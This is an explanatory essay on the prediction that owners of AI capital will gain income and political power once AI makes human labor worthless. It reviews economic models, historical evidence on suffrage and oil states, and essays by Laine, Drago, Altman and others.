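# Owners of AI capital as the main beneficiaries when labor loses its bargaining power

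## Why work gives people power, and what the prediction says

Labor-replacing AI is AI that does most paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, so that human work loses most of its market value. Most households in rich countries live mainly on wages, and because employers and governments need their work and taxes, these households also have some influence over how they are treated. Several essayists and economists have predicted that once machines do the work, both the income and the influence will pass to the people who own the machines: shareholders in AI companies, chipmakers and data centers, and whoever runs those companies. The prediction assumes that AI systems do what their human owners want.

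Economists divide income into what comes from labor and what comes from capital. Labor is work that people do for pay. Capital is what people own that helps to produce things, such as buildings, machines and software, or shares in the companies that own them. The labor share is the part of a country's total income that pays for work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of assets. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Boix (2021) puts the American labor share at about 64 percent in the postwar decades and 58 percent from the mid-1980s on.

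AI capital is the chips, data centers, models and company shares that earn income when AI does work. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work that humans can do. This definition doesn't include price. An AGI that cost more to run than a person's wage and did the job no better would replace few workers. In economics, rent is income above the minimum needed to bring a good or service to market, earned from scarcity or market power. If a firm would have made a chip for 10 but sells it for 40 because nobody else can make one, the extra 30 is rent.

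With these terms, the prediction comes apart into four claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Income moves from wages to capital.
2. Particular owners collect that income, and do not lose it to customers or competitors.
3. Those owners are few, or become few.
4. Their ownership turns into political control.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation goes slowly enough, but collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines reach it. If AI companies compete hard, prices fall toward cost and the gains go to whoever buys their services. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, treats who gets the gains as an open economic question, because the answer depends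 on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to prices. Boix expects owners to take all the returns under full automation, but he is unsure how many owners there would be, because expensive AI would concentrate capital, while AI that made machines cheap might let almost anyone set up a robotized shop. A small, rich class of owners can also still lose elections. Boix thinks voters would push politicians to respond, unless the owners had captured the politicians first.

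A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it sounds. If four claims were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of coming true, the chance of all four coming true would be only about 41 percent. These claims probably aren't independent, because a few very rich owners would find it easier to influence politics than a million modest ones would, so the figure only illustrates how uncertainty accumulates.

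### What a strike is worth

Bargaining power is what a group can demand from others, and it depends on how much they would lose if the group withheld its work, taxes, votes or obedience. People who do hard, skilled and useful work can still have little power if someone or something else could take over right away.

Suppose a factory earns 100 a day when its workers come in and nothing when they strike. The owner would then pay at most 100 a day to have them all back. The workers could earn a total of 20 a day elsewhere, so they won't accept less than that. Any daily wage bill between 20 and 100 is better for both sides than a strike, and if they settle halfway, the workers get 60.

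Now the owner installs machines that keep the factory running almost as well without workers, so a strike costs the owner only 5 a day. The most the workers can hope for drops from 100 to 5, which is less than the 20 they could get elsewhere, so they leave. If machines have spread to other workplaces too, and the workers could get only 1 elsewhere, the two sides may still reach a deal. But splitting the difference now gives the workers 3, even though they are as skilled as before and the factory produces just as much.

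Workers can bargain over automation itself if they do it early. American dockworkers who struck in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting in 2023, after nearly five months on strike. In both cases, which come from Dorrell, strikers used the large losses they could still impose on employers to delay automation that would make those losses much smaller.

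The factory example treats the workforce as one person, but real workers have to organize to have that much power. If a single worker stays home, the owner loses perhaps 1. The owner loses 100 only if everybody stops together. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives the example of medieval peasants, who grew all the food but were too poor, scattered and illiterate to use this as leverage. In Borretti's account, people after AGI would be in constant contact with one another but would have nothing to withhold.

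Governments also depend on workers' earnings. Taxes on employment brought in just over 67 percent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent of British revenue, by Dorrell's figures, so a government whose workers stopped earning would soon run short of money. The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* adds that leaders who need people for both the economy and the army have a reason to keep them content.

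### From factories to votes

The prediction assumes that, over the last two centuries, industrial work gave ordinary people the means to win voting rights and welfare. Factories gathered workers in towns, and employers had reason to want them literate. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that town life and literacy made it easier for large groups to strike if elites refused them political representation.

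*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) uses a formal model to explain why a rich elite would let the poor vote, even though poor voters outnumber rich ones and will tend to tax them. The explanation is that the elite fears revolution and cannot credibly promise to keep sharing its wealth. In the model, the poor can seize the country's capital, though this destroys part of it, and a revolt is worthwhile for them only in some years. In such a year the elite can offer money, but the poor know that the money will stop when the danger passes.

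Suppose the elite transfers 1 a year to the poor, and people value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. A permanent transfer is then worth 10. A transfer that starts in a year when revolt is a threat, and afterwards comes only in such years, is worth 1.9 if the threat arises one year in ten and 9.1 if it arises nine years in ten. If the poor would gain 5 from a revolt, the elite can buy them off with transfers when the threat is frequent. When it is rare, no promise of transfers is big enough, so the elite has to give the poor the vote, which it cannot quietly withdraw. A poor majority then sets the tax every year.

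One odd consequence is that a working class always ready to revolt may get welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe and whose elite built a welfare state decades before the democracy of 1919. In Britain and France, where unions then mattered little, elites extended the vote. There is fairly direct evidence that British elites did so to prevent revolt. Riots preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister who introduced it, Earl Grey, told parliament "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." The act of 1867 came a year after the Hyde Park riots and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent by 1927.

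Examples like these can be cherry-picked, so a statistical test is stronger evidence. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutions abroad to measure how threatened European elites felt between 1820 and 1938. One more revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. This is a correlation, but they estimate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain it away.

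In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people's power comes from their ability to revolt, which they can do without having jobs. The best evidence that workers in particular mattered comes from *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019), which identifies the social group that dominated each major protest movement from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, ahead of those dominated by the urban middle classes, while peasant movements rarely did so. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig point to unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties, which let workers coordinate. This fits what Borretti says about peasants, and it also suggests that the losses workers could cause by stopping a factory were only part of their strength.

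How much AI would change therefore depends on why elites gave way. Labor-replacing AI removes the cause if they could not spare the workers, but if they were frightened of crowds, the difficulty of repression matters more. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the model, which allows for repression, the elite prefers to concede the vote only when it would lose more by repression than it would by sharing power over all future years. AI could also make repression easier (Boix imagines a police force of robots), but that is a separate development from AI that writes contracts or drives lorries, and the two may not come at the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, so their model explains how people won it but not whether they would keep it once their work had lost its value.

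There are three rival explanations for the spread of democracy. The first is war. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth, in *Forged Through Fire*, trace modern democracy to rulers' need for soldiers, and Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *Martial Origins of Democracy*, find that conscription made extensions of male suffrage more likely, though only in wartime. The second is ideas, which probably contributed a good deal to women's suffrage in Britain, but Rousseau and Paine were read all over Europe long before the Swedish and German elites gave way. The third is rising and more equal income. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, argues that early factories ran on unskilled labor, that labor's share of British income fell from about 60 percent in 1800 to 45 percent by 1845, and that universal suffrage came only after industry needed more skilled workers and paid them better.

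Work is still important in Boix's account, because the workers whose pay rose were the ones needed alongside the new machines. The war account departs further from the idea that work gives people power. If it is right, automating armies is much more worrying than automating offices.

### Being poorer, having a smaller share, having less say

People who discuss the prediction often confuse a fall in workers' income with a fall in their share of the country's income, but either can happen without the other. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages. AI then raises the country's income to 1,000 and total wages to 100. Workers are two-thirds richer, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 10. In a slump that cuts wages and profits by the same proportion, workers get poorer but keep their share. So evidence that AI makes everybody better off would not refute the claim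 that income moves to capital, and a falling labor share does not show that anyone has become poorer.

People can also receive land or welfare without having a say in government. Acemoglu and Robinson mention that South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in the reform of 1949, and that Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both countries were fairly equal afterwards, but neither became a democracy until much later. German workers under Bismarck got welfare from a state whose parliament could not appoint ministers.

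In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic (whose shareholders would be among the gainers), distinguishes two problems. The first is lost jobs and inequality. The second is that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose the influence that comes from being necessary to the economy. A note added later to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one of the essays that make the prediction, makes a similar distinction, because many readers had taken the essay to be mainly about inequality between people.

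Trammell and Ho compare a universal basic income, in which the state pays everyone cash, with universal basic capital, in which it gives everyone assets such as company shares. Either remedy can keep people out of poverty and could in principle be large enough to restore their share. But people who live on the cash payment can influence the companies that fund it only through the governments they elect, whereas shareholders may also vote on how the companies behave.

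Trammell and Ho also point to evidence that security doesn't depend on work alone. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose labor has little market value. But these countries fund the payments with taxes from populations in which most other adults still work.

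## The essays that make the prediction

If most adults stop earning, someone other than workers has to pay for the elderly, the disabled and the former workers. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, proposed that company owners and landowners should pay. He expected the price of many kinds of labor to fall toward zero. Labor is the main cost at many stages of production, so goods would get cheap too, especially once robots built other robots. Companies, above all those that use AI, would stay valuable, and so would land, because nobody can make more of it. He wrote that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people would end up worse off without new policies.

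Altman made the economic half of the prediction, but not the political half, almost four years before the essays that made it well known. He wanted to tax companies and land and pay every adult citizen a dividend, and he thought this would be popular enough to make politicians who adopted it early popular too. He assumed that politicians would still need to please voters, and the later essays cast doubt on that assumption.

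Altman has since sounded less sure of the remedy. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labor "could easily get messed up". He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", an allowance of AI to use as they like, but thought that making AI as cheap as possible might be enough. By March 2026, he didn't think anyone knew what to do, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He told an investors' conference that capitalism had relied on some balance between labor and capital, and that this changes if people can't "outwork a GPU" (the kind of chip that runs AI). A warning like this from the head of an AI company also advertises its products, so it is weak evidence that AI will replace most workers.

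### What money can't buy yet

Rudolf Laine made the political half of the prediction in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, from December 2024. Laine thought money would matter more after AGI, though he had often heard people say it would stop mattering. His reason was that AI would let people buy talent, which money is surprisingly bad at buying now.

Someone with a billion dollars can easily get a factory or a data center built, but hiring the best people is harder. A buyer who isn't talented in a field usually can't tell who is. Talented people are rare, and those with credentials to prove it are rarer. Many of them also care about something other than pay. A gifted founder, for example, often has their own project and would make a poor employee. This is why investors pay very high prices for a stake in a startup that consists of a few people and an idea. Laine's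 original example was Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which he described as better funded than SpaceX for most of its history but far behind it. One reader replied that SpaceX had never had less money than Blue Origin. The revised essay, published as a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), leaves out the example, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

AI that can be copied would remove these obstacles. Investors now compete for the one researcher who has made a breakthrough. If that researcher were a program, anyone who could pay for the chips could run one copy or a thousand. Competition among copies would lower the price, and they wouldn't turn down dull work to pursue something more beautiful. Buyers might still find it hard to judge which AI is best, as Laine admitted, but they would no longer have to search through large numbers of very different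 people.

Today, people who start without money sometimes overtake those who have it, because they have talent that money can't easily buy. Laine expects AI to close most of the ways of doing this. Investment funds could pay for hundreds of startups run by AI instead of backing human founders. AI would outdo human scientists. Thinkers such as Keynes and Hayek were influential partly because genius was rare, and with AI it would no longer be rare. He expects politics to be affected least, because voters probably want human politicians, and politicians decide what is allowed.

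That exception is bigger than Laine makes it. Anyone who can still win office without being rich can try to tax the rich. Laine therefore needs a separate reason why governments won't redistribute, and he takes it from history. According to Walter Scheidel's book *The Great Leveler*, large falls in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, the collapse of states, and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. Laine adds that countries racing to build AI would need huge investments and would therefore court the people who can make them. He allows that a new political movement might upset this, for instance because people without jobs would have more time for politics. Scheidel's record is a reason for pessimism, but none of the societies in it had an electorate that mostly lived without wages and had no prospect of earning any, so it is weak evidence of how such voters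 would behave.

If talent no longer helps people rise and governments don't redistribute, people stay roughly where they were when AI replaced labor. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying to Laine in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), argued that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and so would earn about the same return. Suppose one family owns 1,000 and another owns 10, and both earn 50 percent a year and reinvest all of it. After ten years they own about 57,700 and 577, and the first is still a hundred times richer.

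The example also shows that "frozen" is not quite the right word, because the gap can grow. If the poorer family has to live on its returns, it still owns 10 after ten years, and the gap has grown from a hundredfold to more than five-thousandfold. Saving can also make a poorer person much wealthier. Alexander imagines that investments grow a thousandfold in a year and that everybody gets a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbor who spends everything has no savings. Both are still far behind a person who started with a billion.

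Laine describes three possible results. The best resembles a much richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone lives well on income that no human works for, and status comes from connections such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. In a worse one, AI trillionaires become a permanent aristocracy with almost unchecked power. In the worst, humanity dies out, possibly because competition slowly moves resources from people to AI.

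The two versions of the essay differ on how much power the rich would have. In the original, Laine expected them to have more power than today's rich, but not necessarily over other people, as long as liberal institutions stayed strong. He also thought political institutions might preserve humane values for a long time. The revision, by Drago and Laine, leaves out both qualifications. The original is therefore a much weaker source than the revision for the claim that owners will come to rule.

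Many people read Laine's essay as mainly about inequality and took "capital" to mean only money, though he also meant factories, data centers and software. Others discussed whether to save for the future. Laine himself worried that institutions treat people well partly because they benefit from doing so, and that this benefit would end after AGI. He also feared a society in which nobody can rise from below and change anything. He had asked readers not to respond by taking a job in finance, and a year later he wished he had stressed this more.

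### Companies without people

Drago and Laine start with a company where an AI system can do any task of a junior employee 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. The system costs $10,000 a year to run, at least 80 percent less than the employee. Few firms would fire everyone at once, because the first systems have faults and mass layoffs look bad. Most would hire fewer beginners. As the systems improve, firms stop hiring beginners altogether, and then managers use a recession or a bad quarter as an excuse to dismiss the junior staff. Middle managers follow. Eventually only the top executives are left, directing a mass of AI agents, and a few boards may decide that AI does that job better as well. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" because it moves up the organization chart from the bottom.

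Drago and Laine call the last stage speculative, and they list things that could slow the earlier ones, including regulation, unions, skeptical managers and work that depends on prestige or personal contact. If a company did reach the last stage, only its board and shareholders would still have any power over it. Employees now get some of what they want because they can leave. Drago and Laine mention technology companies that do their workers' laundry, which adds little revenue but may keep someone from joining a competitor.

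Drago and Laine argue that companies would still have customers if nobody earned wages, because they can sell to one another and to governments. Suppose a mining company sells metal to a robot maker, the robot maker supplies a power company, the power company sells electricity to a data center, and the data center runs the AI that manages the mine. No household has to buy anything, and whatever is left over goes to the owners, who might spend it on a colony on Mars, a very comfortable life, or protection against losing what they have.

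Businesses that depend on ordinary customers would lose out in this economy. In Drago and Laine's example, a cafe chain becomes irrelevant while the landlord and the energy company make more money than ever. So even in this account, owners of capital benefit only if other rich buyers still want what they own.

The loop is possible in principle because a company needs customers with money, however they got it. For the same reason, an economy without wages could go on serving ordinary people if they had dividends or state payments. Whether they get them is a political question that the loop doesn't settle. In Drago and Laine's example, parents may always want human teachers, but a government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without incomes can't pay instead.

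### Owners, or "powerful actors"

These essays are only partly a prediction about shareholders. Drago and Laine define "powerful actors" as large organizations with a lot of resources, such as states, corporations and bureaucracies. Most of their central chapter is about why such organizations would stop investing in people. In it, they place control of AI with the AI companies, the states where those companies are based, and the firms that supply materials, chips, robots and electricity.

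Drago and Laine call the AI companies "the new rentiers" (a rentier lives on income from owning something) and expect them to collect rents from all economic activity by selling AI to whoever wants to replace workers. They write that companies aim to enrich their owners, and that people who have built up a lot of capital will have goals of their own. The revised version of Laine's essay makes the most explicit claim about owners, that those with significant capital when AI replaces labor have a permanent advantage. In its aristocracy scenario, the rulers are trillionaires.

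When readers pressed him on this, Laine answered that he expected states to remain the most powerful institutions, and that it makes little difference to his argument whether states or companies run the data centers. He is right about the data centers, because a worker whose labor is worthless has no leverage over either. But the distinction matters for the claim that owners benefit, since a state that ran the data centers itself, or taxed them heavily, could neglect its citizens without enriching shareholders. If companies do collect the money, who benefits depends on who holds the shares, which the essays mostly don't discuss.

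### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's title comes from the "resource curse", economists' name for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. They attribute this to incentives, because a government funded by taxes on its people gains when they are educated and productive, while one funded by oil needs only a few people to pump the oil and guard it. They argue that AI would be worse than oil because it doesn't run out and eventually needs nobody to extract it.

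The strength of this argument depends on its cases. The first is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion and where about 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals don't bring in any government revenue. The quoted World Bank passage attributes the poverty to conflict, upheaval and authoritarian rule. Some of that conflict may well have been about minerals, but the proposed mechanism is that a government neglects its people because it has ample income from other sources.

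Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a much better test. The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length. Both countries had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

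With income and type of government so similar, something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers want above all to stay in power and will otherwise keep the money. Rulers therefore build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did, Oman in particular. Acemoglu and Robinson similarly argue that nineteenth-century elites made concessions out of fear. Neither ruler in the comparison needed his people's work very much, so it shows that people can do well or terribly under a government that doesn't need their work, but not that they will be abandoned.

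Drago and Laine argue that rulers' fear of an uprising won't protect people from AI-rich autocrats. The rulers would still have an incentive to neglect them, and could return to repression whenever the danger passed. AI would also help the state find nearly every plotter, and cheap armed drones could defeat an uprising. Oman is some evidence against the worry about a return to repression, since child mortality there was still very low in 2010, four decades after it began to improve. The argument about surveillance and drones is stronger, but oil states can't be used to test it because they have all needed human soldiers and police.

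Norway offers a reason for optimism. Its sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public budget or to citizens, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its standard of living is among the highest in the world. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those which were already fairly democratic did not. The United States, home to some of the big AI companies, was a democracy long before AI, so on this evidence it should look more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine answer that few states are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom in the world had declined for nineteen years in a row, according to the monitoring group Freedom House.

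A better reason not to rely too much on Norway is that its government still depends on workers. By Drago and Laine's own figures, oil brings in only about 30 percent of state revenue, and the other 70 percent comes from the rest of the economy. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but nobody has seen how Norway would behave if it no longer needed workers.

They propose a warning sign that the same figures undermine. They write that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when governments' revenues look more like those of Norway, Saudi Arabia and Congo than like the rich-country average, in which company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022. But Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, nearly the same share as Norway gets from oil, so a measure that groups the two together can't show whether a government is about to neglect its people.

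Drago and Laine take another historical argument from work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology limits the kinds of society that can survive competition. Bronze weapons were very effective but scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as armies of foot soldiers replaced the chariots, power spread and inequality fell. This supports the idea that people have more say when rulers need them. But the rulers needed them as soldiers, which fits the view that war spread democracy better than it fits the view that paid work did.

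### Whether today's owners keep what they have

The most relevant replies to Laine's essay are about whether the people who own capital today will still own it after AGI. According to a prominent reply in the forum discussion, saving for life after AGI is a bad plan even if the economy still uses money. Whoever controls the AI systems might redistribute wealth equally, or they might give it to people they like, in which case being on good terms with the leaders of an AI project would be worth more than any number of shares. The United States and China might also fight over AGI, which could wipe out the savings or kill the saver. Laine agreed with most of this and said he had never meant to give advice about saving.

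A share is a legal claim, and it has value because courts and police will enforce it. Laine argues that states treated workers well partly because they needed them. The same reasoning applies to someone who only holds shares. Once the data centers exist, the people who run them, or the government that guards them, may need that shareholder no more than they need a former office worker. One reader asked how much of its capital the French nobility still had at the end of the revolution. Proof of ownership also depends on records that courts can trust, and AI makes convincing forgeries easy to produce.

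The forum post *on owning galaxies* goes further and blames a lack of imagination for the belief that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. That may be fair about galaxies, but it is a less convincing reply to someone who expects the change to take decades, because then there might never be a day when property law obviously stops applying. Existing owners would use the courts and their lobbyists to defend their claims throughout. Their chances would be better if AI arrived gradually than if a single company or state suddenly got far ahead.

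Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, thinks governments are fairly likely to step in. They could demand that AI systems obey the state rather than the company that made them, or several AI companies could keep one another from overthrowing the government. Normal democratic politics would then continue, and voters who now reject wealth taxes because capitalism still drives growth might change their minds once billionaires are immortal and unemployed. He suggests that someone in government should already be asking AI companies whose orders their models are meant to follow if the company and the government disagree. If the models are meant to follow the government, shareholders could own all of an AI company and still have little power.

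Some readers argued instead that wealth would hardly matter because everyone would be so rich. A planet might cost what a house costs today, and owning a whole planet is not much better than owning half of one. Laine replied that this depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, as economists commonly assume, a person with a galaxy gains as much from doubling their wealth as a person who spends $1,000 a day, and will try just as hard to do it. The readers' argument also addresses only comfort. Influence over what a society does depends on how much wealth a person has compared with others, even when everyone is rich. Other readers expected value to move from today's AI companies to whatever became scarce next, which would change who the owners are.

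By January 2026 the argument had become a Silicon Valley joke about having only a few years left to "escape the permanent underclass". Alexander, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, lists Laine's essay among the joke's sources and says that the people spreading it are well off and afraid of not being rich enough. He pictures total annihilation as an ocean and limitless plenty as a continent, with "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between them on which oligarchs take over. The size of that shoreline depends on how one classifies Laine's best case, the rich and static Norway. Alexander could count it as part of the continent because its citizens would have everything they need, but Laine counts it as a loss because hardly any of them could change how they are governed.

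## How income moves from wages to capital

Laine, Drago and Altman all expect income to move from wages to capital once AI can do the work. Whether it does depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labor. Adding capital raises capital's share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

The standard formula treats a country as one firm that makes output Y from capital K and labor L:

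Y = A × [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

Here A is the level of technology, a is the weight on capital, and r is 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity. If firms compete, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Calculus gives that amount as a × K^(r−1) × Y / S, where S is everything in the square brackets. Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives its share. With k for capital per worker, this simplifies to:

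capital share = a × k^r / (a × k^r + 1 − a)

Suppose the weight on capital is 0.4 and each worker starts with one unit of capital. The capital share is then 40 percent whatever the elasticity. Now capital per worker rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and k^r is 0.1, so the capital share is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and k^r is 3.16, so the share is 1.26 / 1.86, or about 68 percent. If output per worker was 100 at the start, the full results are:

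| | Output per worker | Wage | Capital income per worker | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 10 | 6% |
| After, elasticity 1 | 251 | 151 | 100 | 40% |
| After, elasticity 2 | 348 | 112 | 236 | 68% |

Wages rise in all three cases, including the one where workers' share falls from 60 percent to 32 percent. In this formula, more capital never lowers wages. For wages to fall, machines have to take over tasks people used to do, which changes the formula.

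### Why the past looks different

To explain low elasticities, the economist Philip Trammell points out that a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, he also imagines a desert where a few people own all the oases. If each owner digs more wells, water eventually gets so cheap that the owners earn less in total than before, and everyone else benefits. He thinks capital has behaved like this water, so when the rich saved more, they raised wages and lowered the return on their own savings.

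Most of the evidence supports Trammell's view that capital does not easily replace labor. He cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found this for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly try to save labor, which would be odd if labor were easy to replace. The best-known dissenter is Thomas Piketty, who assumed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*. According to Trammell, Piketty's only evidence was that capital and its share of income were both unusually low in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, which heavy regulation could also explain.

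The consensus is incomplete. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that published estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5. Their own estimates are 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries combined, though the second is too imprecise to rule out a value above 1.

All of these estimates come from economies whose machines needed people to run them. A firm with ten excavators and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh excavator, but it would gain a lot from one that drove itself. Trammell expects that robots and computers will eventually be able to work without human help, and that the share of income going to their owners will then approach 100 percent. The existing estimates can't test his prediction, because nobody has yet measured an economy whose machines could work without people.

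### When compute can copy any worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what such an economy would look like. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He mainly assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough compute, though some kinds might take so much that nobody would use AI for them, and that the amount of compute grows without limit.

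Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, delivering goods or doing science. If its supply stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it, and its price stays within bounds. As examples, he suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and possibly academic economics.

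AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose only people ran power grids. As compute made everything else more plentiful, grid operators would become increasingly expensive, until replicating their work was worth almost any amount of compute. Restrepo argues that people would not keep such work by specializing in what they do comparatively well, because the AI side of this trade becomes too large to depend on human labor, which has stopped growing, for anything essential.

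Once compute can do the same work as people, compute and labor each add to output without making the other more productive. A worker in a bottleneck job then earns the value of the compute needed to do the same work. Suppose a unit of compute produces $5,000 of output a year and a job takes ten units to replicate, so the wage is $50,000. With 100 such workers and 1,000 units of machine compute, output is $10 million, and half goes to workers. If machine compute grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $500 million. Each worker still earns $50,000, but labor's share of output falls to 1 percent.

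People would keep some supplementary jobs, but only as long as their pay stayed below the cost of the compute needed to automate the work. So in Restrepo's basic model, wages stop growing, the labor share tends to zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. In a second version, AI also does research, which makes each unit of compute more productive. His equations then imply that wages grow without limit, but the labor share still tends to zero because compute grows as well.

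This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains perform 80,000 times as many operations as the computers could, so by this measure, computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold before the labor share had to fall below half. The fall would come sooner if AI could do a job with much less computation than a brain uses, as calculators already do for arithmetic.

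Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than in a world without AI. In Restrepo's thought experiment, a few workers move to a zone where AI is banned, work exactly as people did before, and produce what they used to earn. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. The argument covers only total wages, so people with a once-scarce skill could still earn much less. It also fails if the zone needs land or energy that data centers need too. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but workers who own no land might not benefit.

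In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. They point out that Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, while the real one is already partly automated. They also note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Finally, they question his assumption that workers are paid what they add to output, since shareholders of AI firms might gain overwhelming political power and change how income is divided.

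Their other doubts are about compute. Annual gains in processor performance fell from 52 percent around 2000 to 4 percent by 2018. They cite a study of visual tasks that machines can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also mention ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI score was then 16 percent. That example is out of date because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Expensive compute would delay Restrepo's result, possibly for a long time, but would not change where the economy ends up unless compute stopped growing.

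### A race between automation and investment

Before machines can do everything, wages could follow several paths. In the model that Dorrell describes, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into tiny tasks and order them by how hard they are to automate. The tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in most of their simulations, but a machine that can do a task fully replaces a person in it. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into those that remain.

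In one example, each worker starts with ten units of capital, and the tasks are especially strong complements. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then start to fall soon afterwards. By the time machines can do about 91 percent, wages have dropped by about 85 percent, even though the remaining tasks still need people. A labor market that looks healthy is therefore poor evidence that further automation won't hurt workers.

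Investment works in the other direction. If owners build more machines for the automated tasks, people become scarce again in the remaining ones and their pay rises. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative numbers, capital grows by 18 percent a year in the long run, and the result depends on what fraction of the remaining tasks machines take over each year:

- Below 9 percent, wages keep up with output and the labor share settles at a constant level.
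- Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow forever, but more slowly than output. At 12 percent, for instance, wages grow by 12 percent a year and output by 18, so the labor share shrinks toward zero.
- Above 18 percent, wages collapse and stay low.

Korinek and Suh write that the labor share goes to one in the middle case, but this must be a slip, because wages grow more slowly than output in that case, so their share of it falls.

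Their simulations include full automation in twenty years and in five, the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton guessed in May 2023. In both, wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster one. In another simulation, where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, wages also collapse but start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

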